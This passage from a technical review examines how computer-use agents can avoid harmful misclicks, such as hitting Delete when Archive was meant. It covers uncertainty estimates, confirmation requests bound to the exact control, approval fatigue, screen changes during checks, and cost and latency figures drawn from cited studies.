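| Liu and colleagues, average of 17 models | 59.1% | At most 19.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, ConflictGuard on five models | 58.6% | Not reported; success on feasible instructions fell 2.6 points |
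| Hu and colleagues, Faithful-Agent | 91.1% | 5.2% |
| Wu and colleagues, VeriOS-Agent-32B | Not reported; identified 74.9% of situations | At most 30.5% |

None of these studies tests whether an agent stops when it is unsure of a target's location. AgentAbstain's agents call functions by name, so they can't hit Delete while aiming for Archive. Huang and colleagues count a click as correct if it lands within 14% of the screen's dimensions from the reference point. On the mail list's screen, a click could miss by 268 pixels horizontally and still count as correct, even though Delete is only 32 pixels from Archive.

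Faithful-Agent's training reward also gives substantial credit for near misses. By the published formula, a click on the centre of Delete instead of Archive would earn about 76% of the action credit for a perfect click. VeriOS-Agent isn't allowed to ask a second question about a step once the user has answered, so it has to click even if it still can't locate the icon. AdaGround and LookAgain use screenshots to decide whether to abstain, but their reported refusal rates are for cases where the target is missing.

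### What triggers a request for confirmation?

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of people supervising computer-use agents, OpenAI's browser agent Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order. It didn't ask before choosing among several valid options, which frustrated participants. Operator therefore asked based on the kind of action, and even doubt about what the user wanted did not reliably make it ask.

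Other products use similar triggers. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can require confirmation before system-level actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two forms of human review in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, in which the user either approves a proposed action or takes back control to change its details or add context. The report also cites measurements by Anthropic in which agents checked in with users more often on complex tasks. This behavior is closer to a response to uncertainty, but it concerns the task rather than where to click.

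*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation in more cases, whenever the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It also advises developers to set an explicit rule for each of several kinds of action, including transferring money, deleting, changing permissions and sending messages to outsiders. An uncertain click could count as ambiguous, but only if the program measures the uncertainty.

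A rule based only on the intended action, like Magentic-UI's filter, misses a click that was meant for Archive but lands on Delete. The agent in *InfraMind* (2025), built for industrial management software, comes closer to solving this. Before acting on an element, it compares the element's image with a database of sensitive controls. If it finds a match, it shows the user a dialog to approve or reject the action.

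This would catch the slip onto Delete if the program compared the image under the final click point with the database of sensitive icons. If it instead compared the element the agent meant to click, Archive, it would find no match and let the click through. A click on a sensitive icon that isn't in the database could also get through.

### Approving an action is different from approving a click

Suppose the agent asks, "Shall I archive this message?" and the user agrees. The model then outputs (955, 500), the click lands at pixel 1833, and the mail program permanently deletes the message. The user was right to approve the plan, but the error came later, when the agent clicked.

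Under the expected-cost rule, asking the user is worse than not asking if the question doesn't reduce the chance of a misclick. At a 10% chance of hitting Delete, the interruption adds 2 to the expected loss, raising it from 10 to 12.

If the agent marks the exact click on the screenshot and users reject 80% of the marks that are on Delete, the expected loss falls to 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4, ignoring correct clicks that users reject by mistake. At this level of risk, asking is worthwhile if users catch more than 20% of the wrong marks. If the chance of hitting Delete is only 3%, users have to catch more than two thirds.

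### Binding approval to the marked element

A request that protects against the slip has to come after the program has calculated the click point. It could work as follows:

1. The program fixes the final click point, after any zooming and checking.
2. It looks up the control under that point in the accessibility tree. If there is no tree, a model names the control without seeing the instruction.
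3. If the control doesn't match the plan, the program cancels the click and sends the agent back to find Archive. The user doesn't need to see a request to press the wrong button.
4. If the control is dangerous or the program can't identify it, the program shows the user an enlarged picture with the click marked. The picture includes the neighbouring icons and the sender's name, and the mark leaves the icon visible.
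5. The text describes the effect of the control under the point: "Press Delete on the landlord's letter of 3 December. You will not be able to recover it."
6. If the user approves, the program checks that the same control in the same row is still under the point, then clicks there without asking the model for new coordinates.

The last step matters because the screen can change while the user reads. If a new email arrives, every row moves down and the approved point lands on a different email. The program should then cancel the approval and ask again. Each approval should also cover only one click, so agreeing to delete one newsletter doesn't authorise the next deletion.

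The agent's request to the user needs both the picture and the text. The user needs the sender's name to notice if the agent has picked the wrong row. They also need the picture because the text could be wrong if a model mistook the bin for the Archive box, but the picture would still show the bin.

The approval request in *Designing for Doubt* should name the specific action and its key details so that the user isn't agreeing to a vague warning. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian enforce their pauses with a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The program checks that the required fields are present and that it can confirm the relevant state. A separate model then judges whether the user has explicitly authorised the action.

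The program was tested with seven models on 144 simulated staffing and server-management tasks, of which 120 were hazardous and 24 were authorised. It blocked 87.5% to 90.8% of the hazardous tasks and let through 75% to 91.7% of the authorised ones. In some of the hazardous tasks counted as unblocked, the agent refused before calling a tool, so the system as a whole prevented more of them than the block rate shows.

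Putting the same policy in the prompt worked much less predictably. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks with no policy, 22 with the intercepting program and 1 with the policy in its prompt. A developer should therefore build the approval request into the program that sends the clicks, instead of relying on the model to follow a policy in its prompt.

The proposal would miss the slip onto Delete if used without changes. The call "click at (955, 500)" has both required fields, the inbox has loaded, and the user asked the agent to archive the letter. Nothing in the call indicates deletion, so it could pass all the checks.

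The fix is to translate the coordinates into a named action before the checks run, so that the program evaluates "press Delete on the landlord's letter". The policy for Delete then applies, and the separate model can detect that the user authorised only archiving. The proposal therefore works for clicks if the key details include the element that the click will hit. Its published tests don't show how reliably a program could translate coordinates into elements.

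### When users stop reading the requests

Even a well-designed request fails if the user approves it without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that participants became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. It warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of trust. A program that learned from past approvals could therefore stop asking about deletions when the user still wants to be asked.

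*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A prompt like "Allow click at (955, 500)?" would have the same flaw, since it doesn't show what the click would do.

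*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking the user more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 Archive clicks, ten of which would land on Delete. If it asks about all of them, a tired user might catch only three of the ten errors, and the agent would delete seven emails. If it asks about only the 100 most uncertain clicks, and eight of the errors are among them, a user who is still attentive might catch 90% of those eight. The agent would then delete about three emails on average. These catch rates are invented, but the example shows how a good uncertainty score can prevent more errors than frequent confirmation.

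Checking which control is under each click point reduces the number of requests further. If the accessibility tree is reliable, the program can let the clicks on Archive through, cancel the ten that would hit Delete by mistake, and ask the user only about intended deletions.

Evidence on how well people supervise agents is mixed. In 14 of the 16 tasks in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants were less likely to fall for manipulative designs when supervising an agent. They often avoided these designs by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't identified the manipulation. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. A request that pauses the screen and puts the text beside the marked element avoids that problem.

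According to Anthropic's measurements, cited in the Singapore report, experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. Interrupting can help when an agent has started a long task badly, but it comes too late to stop a permanent deletion that takes a single click.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the confirmation prompt show whether the user can recover from the action, and that the agent ask for stronger confirmation when recovery is difficult or impossible. In the mail list, moving an email to the trash might need no confirmation, while deleting it permanently might require the user to select the sender's name from a short list. This takes longer than pressing Approve, but it makes the user check the row.

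*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction, monitoring for careless approvals, and planting errors to test whether users are paying attention. For clicks, the program could occasionally show an approval request with the mark on the wrong icon and the click disabled. If the user approves it, the program could suggest a break or stop accepting quick approvals for dangerous controls. Users would need to know about these tests in advance, and too many tests would add to their fatigue.

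Planting errors would also show how often people notice that a marked click is on the wrong control, which none of these studies measured. If users rejected 40 of 50 such requests, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. Even at a 66% catch rate, asking would be worthwhile if the click had a 10% chance of hitting Delete. At a 3% chance, the benefit would about equal the burden of asking.

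## What do the extra checks cost, and when are they worth it?

Questions take the user's attention, while model checks take time and money. A plain click takes one model call, and the table shows how much each method multiplies that. The last column assumes that calls run in parallel unless one depends on another's output.

| Method | Model calls per click | Calls that must run one after another |
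|---|---|---|
| Plain click | 1 | 1 |
| One fixed crop | 2 | 2 |
| UI-Zoomer | 8, or 9 with a zoom | 1 or 2 |
| SafeGround | 10, or 11 with a handover | 1 or 2 |
| AdaGround with Qwen3-VL-8B | 12–13 on average | About 6 |
| DiMo-GUI | 5 to about 15 | 3 to about 8 |

DiMo-GUI needs so many calls because it runs its whole series of zooms twice, once for text and once for icons.

Ten samples of the same click use the same screenshot and instruction, so a server can generate them in parallel. A zoom has to wait for the previous answer, which determines where to crop. Samples can also share most of the work. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that a small grounding model read almost 200 tokens for each one it wrote. Software that keeps the processed screenshot in memory can therefore produce ten short answers with much less than ten times the work of one. A developer who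 sends ten separate requests to a vendor may still pay for the screenshot ten times.

More samples don't always help. UI-Zoomer's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro peaked at eight samples and fell slightly at 12 and 16, according to Tang and colleagues. *SafeGround* reports that its uncertainty score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from five to ten samples but hardly changed from ten to 15.

### Measured running times

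Wang and colleagues timed Qwen3-VL-8B on 150 instructions from each of three benchmarks, using one GPU and making one call at a time.

| Benchmark | Plain click | Fixed crop | AdaGround | AdaGround, slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-G | 0.9 s | 3.1 s | 13.3 s | Over 18.3 s |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 1.8 s | 4.2 s | 14.9 s | Over 21.4 s |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 4.7 s | 7.3 s | 24.9 s | Over 45.8 s |

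AdaGround reads 6 to 12 times as many visual tokens as a plain click. Running its independent calls in parallel would make it faster but wouldn't reduce the computation. Some of its parts gain more for the time they take than others. On OSWorld-G, the abstention check adds only 0.6 seconds and accounts for 2.5 of the 11.4 points gained. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the second search adds 3.5 seconds and gains 0.6 points.

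Tang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown for DiMo-GUI's repeated cropping. A run through ScreenSpot-v2 took 36 minutes without it (about 1.7 seconds per instruction) and 6 hours 43 minutes with it (about 19 seconds). This elevenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' description of the method's computational overhead as minimal.

UI-Zoomer took much less extra time. When Tang and colleagues set its threshold so that nearly every instruction went to the zoom stage, the run on ScreenSpot-v2 lengthened from about 5:50 to 10:20. They don't say whether these are minutes and seconds or hours and minutes, but the ratio is about 1.8 in both cases. If the shorter run already included the eight samples, one zoom added 77% to the total time. It would have added only about an eighth if the samples had run one after another at the same speed. This fits the expectation that parallel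 samples cause less delay than successive zooms.

### How often SafeGround hands over

*SafeGround* plots how often the open model passes a click to Gemini 3 Pro, which happens less as the error limit loosens, but doesn't list the rates. The published accuracies imply a minimum rate. Holo1.5-7B hits 52.4% of the targets. If at most 34% of the clicks it keeps are wrong, at least 66% are right, so it can keep at most 52.4 ÷ 66 = 79% of its clicks and must pass on at least 21%.

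| Error limit | Holo1.5-7B: minimum handover | Accuracy with handover | UI-TARS-1.5-7B: minimum handover | Accuracy with handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 21% | 58.7% | 37% | 53.7% |
| 38% | 15% | 57.9% | 33% | 54.7% |
| 42% | 10% | 55.7% | 28% | 53.0% |
| 46% | 3% | 53.2% | 23% | 50.4% |
| 50% | 0% | 52.4% | 17% | 47.9% |

The true rates are higher, because the uncertainty score also sends some correct clicks to Gemini. At a limit of 50%, Holo's accuracy is the same as without SafeGround, so the ten samples don't improve it.

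With the handover at the 34% limit, 100 clicks take 1,000 calls to Holo and at least 21 to Gemini. This is cheaper than sending all 100 clicks to Gemini only if a call to Holo costs less than about 8% as much as a call to Gemini. If a person took Gemini's place, the agent would ask them at least eight questions during a task of 40 clicks on screens this difficult.

### Where the time goes in a whole task

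A check that makes a click ten times slower may lengthen the whole task by much less. Abhyankar and colleagues profiled two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 desktop tasks. Both agents use a large model to plan and a small one to locate the target, a step called grounding. Planning took 53% of Agent S2's time and 75% of GTA1's, while grounding took 3.9% and 1.8%. Making ten grounding calls in a row instead of one would therefore lengthen the tasks by about 35% and 16%, and parallel calls would add less. Grounding accounted for under 1% of GTA1's bill, so ten calls would raise the bill by less than 9%.

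These shares don't apply when one large model both plans and clicks, because each sample may then repeat the reasoning as well. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) timed such an agent, built on MiMo-V2.6-Flash, on 100 OSWorld tasks. An average task took 666 seconds, which works out to about 23 seconds per step, 16 of them in model calls. The extra 2.2 seconds for a fixed crop on OSWorld-G would lengthen that step by about a tenth, and the extra 12.4 seconds for AdaGround would lengthen it by about half. These comparisons are rough because the two groups used different hardware.

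Much of the remaining time is avoidable waiting. *cua-speedrun* (2026) profiled two environments for testing agents, both of which pause for two seconds after every action. In one of them, Gym-Anything, a click took 2.8 seconds excluding model time, and 2.1 seconds of that was fixed pauses. Su and colleagues replaced such pauses with NightWatch, a small model that monitors the screen and resumes the agent once the screen has settled. This cut the time outside model calls from 6.9 to 4.5 seconds per step, saving about as much time as a fixed crop adds.

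Wrong clicks take time too. In one of GTA1's tasks, the planner correctly chose to open a list of search engines, but the grounding model kept clicking near the browser's tabs. The planner stopped after 18 steps, which took 27 minutes and cost $8.47. Abhyankar and colleagues found correct plans with repeated wrong coordinates in 23% of GTA1's failures.

### A budget for 40 clicks

Suppose a task in the mail list takes 40 clicks, 38 to archive letters and two to delete newsletters. The agent makes 40 calls if it uses one per click, and 400 if it samples every click ten times. If it samples only the two deletions ten times each, it makes 38 + 20 = 58 calls.

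The 58-call plan doesn't cover most of the risk, because every Archive icon has a Delete icon beside it. Suppose one click in 200 hits Delete instead of Archive, or hits the wrong Delete icon, and any check catches 80% of these errors. Without checks, 100 such tasks would include 3,800 Archive clicks, 19 of which would delete a letter, and 200 Delete clicks, one of which would delete the wrong letter.

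| Plan | Calls per task | Wrong deletions per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 40 | 20 |
| Ten samples for intended deletions only | 58 | 19.2 |
| Ten samples for every click | 400 | 4 |
| Name the control under every click, and ten samples for intended deletions | 98 | 4 |

In the last plan, a model names each marked control without seeing the instruction. This gives the same protection as the 400-call plan with about a quarter of the calls. The ten samples are still useful for the intended deletions, because the name "Delete" doesn't show which row the icon belongs to. The catch rate is invented, and sampling in particular could catch fewer errors if the model makes the same mistake every time.

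Each naming call has to wait for the click's coordinates. If a call takes about a second, the 40 calls add about 40 seconds to a task that takes about 15 minutes at 23 seconds per step.

An accessibility tree could replace the naming calls, but generating it also takes time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the full tree took 3 to 26 seconds to generate, with the longest times in programs with many elements, such as LibreOffice. At that speed, 40 lookups would take 2 to 17 minutes. Some accessibility interfaces can return just the control at a given point, which should be much faster and is worth trying first.

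### When the screen changes during the check

The longer a check takes, the more likely the screen is to change before the click, for example because a new email pushes every row down. If emails arrive every ten minutes on average, the chance of one arriving is 0.15% during a plain click, which takes 0.9 seconds, and 2.2% during AdaGround's 13.3 seconds.

*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem to how browsers work. A page's own scripts and timers keep changing it, and the browser treats the agent as just another source of input. The agent therefore can't check and click in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

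Su and colleagues classed 17.4% of the MiMo agent's steps on OSWorld as stale, meaning that the screen changed before the agent could act. Most of these changes were probably harmless. When NightWatch checked the target before each action, it cancelled only about three actions per 100 tasks.

The usual remedy is to take a fresh screenshot just before the click and cancel the click if something relevant has changed. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes this as a defence against attackers who alter the screen, but it also works against accidental changes. In Gym-Anything, capturing and transferring a screenshot took about half a second.

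Deciding what counts as a relevant change is harder. The same paper points out that comparing the whole screen can flag small animations, while comparing a small patch around the click misses a window that opens elsewhere. A small patch has a worse flaw in the mail list, because the area around the Delete icon looks exactly the same after every row moves down by one. The program should compare the whole row, including the sender's name and the date.

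False alarms can do more harm than the time spent on an extra screenshot. Su and colleagues tested the defence from *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* on 49 web tasks with changing pages. The defence lowered the MiMo agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%, mostly because it didn't distinguish routine refreshes from changes that mattered. NightWatch checks whether the target is still there and uncovered, which takes about a quarter of a second. The agent succeeded on 44.2% of the tasks with NightWatch. When Su and colleagues removed only this check from NightWatch, success fell to 36.1%, and the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. Success rates varied by several points between runs, so the rise in changed targets is stronger evidence that the check helps.

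An agent should therefore run its slow checks first and compare screenshots last. If the row has changed, the agent has to locate the target again. A change in the last fraction of a second can still go undetected. Checking will not help if the page changes faster than the model can answer.

### The break-even condition

A check is worth making when the harm it prevents exceeds its own cost plus the cost of its false alarms. Suppose a click has a chance p of causing a loss L. The check costs c, catches a share d of the harmful clicks and wrongly stops a share f of the others. Each stopped click costs q, for example because the agent asks the user. The check pays when

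p × d × (L − q) > c + (1 − p) × f × q

The left side is the harm prevented minus the cost of dealing with the errors caught. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of its false alarms. With the earlier values for a permanent deletion (L = 100, q = 2, c = 0.5, d = 80% and f = 5%), the threshold is again a p of about 0.8%.

Even a free check would be worthwhile only if p were above 0.13%, because false alarms would still interrupt the user. A developer whose agent rarely makes mistakes may therefore gain more by reducing false alarms than by making the check cheaper. With these values, checking all 40 clicks would lead to about two needless questions per task, which adds to approval fatigue.

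If a wrong click does less harm than interrupting the user with a question, as with starring a message by mistake, the check is never worth running. It might be worth running if the agent responded to an alarm by looking again instead of asking, since q would then be only a few more calls.

When a wrong click only wastes time, the same reasoning applies with seconds as the unit. The break-even time is the extra time per click divided by the extra share of correct answers. The table applies this to the times and accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured for Qwen3-VL-8B. AdaGround's rows use the fixed crop as the baseline, because a developer who already has the crop needs to know what the rest of AdaGround adds.

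| Benchmark | Change | Extra time per click | Extra correct answers per 100 | Pays if a wrong click wastes more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Plain click to fixed crop | 2.6 s | 12.2 | 21 seconds |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Fixed crop to AdaGround | 17.6 s | 2.7 | 11 minutes |
| OSWorld-G | Plain click to fixed crop | 2.2 s | 6.0 | 37 seconds |
| OSWorld-G | Fixed crop to AdaGround | 10.2 s | 5.4 | 3 minutes |
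| ScreenSpot-v2 | Plain click to fixed crop | 2.4 s | −0.2 | Never pays |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Fixed crop to AdaGround | 10.7 s | 0.0 | Never pays |

At 23 seconds per step, a wrong click that wastes one step and takes another to undo loses 46 seconds. That loss justifies the crop on small targets but not the rest of AdaGround, at least while its calls run one at a time. AdaGround's break-even times are longer, and a wrong click is more likely to reach them when the agent gets stuck in a loop like GTA1's or when the click can't be undone. Because the benchmarks don't record harm, the developer has to estimate p and L separately for a control like Delete.
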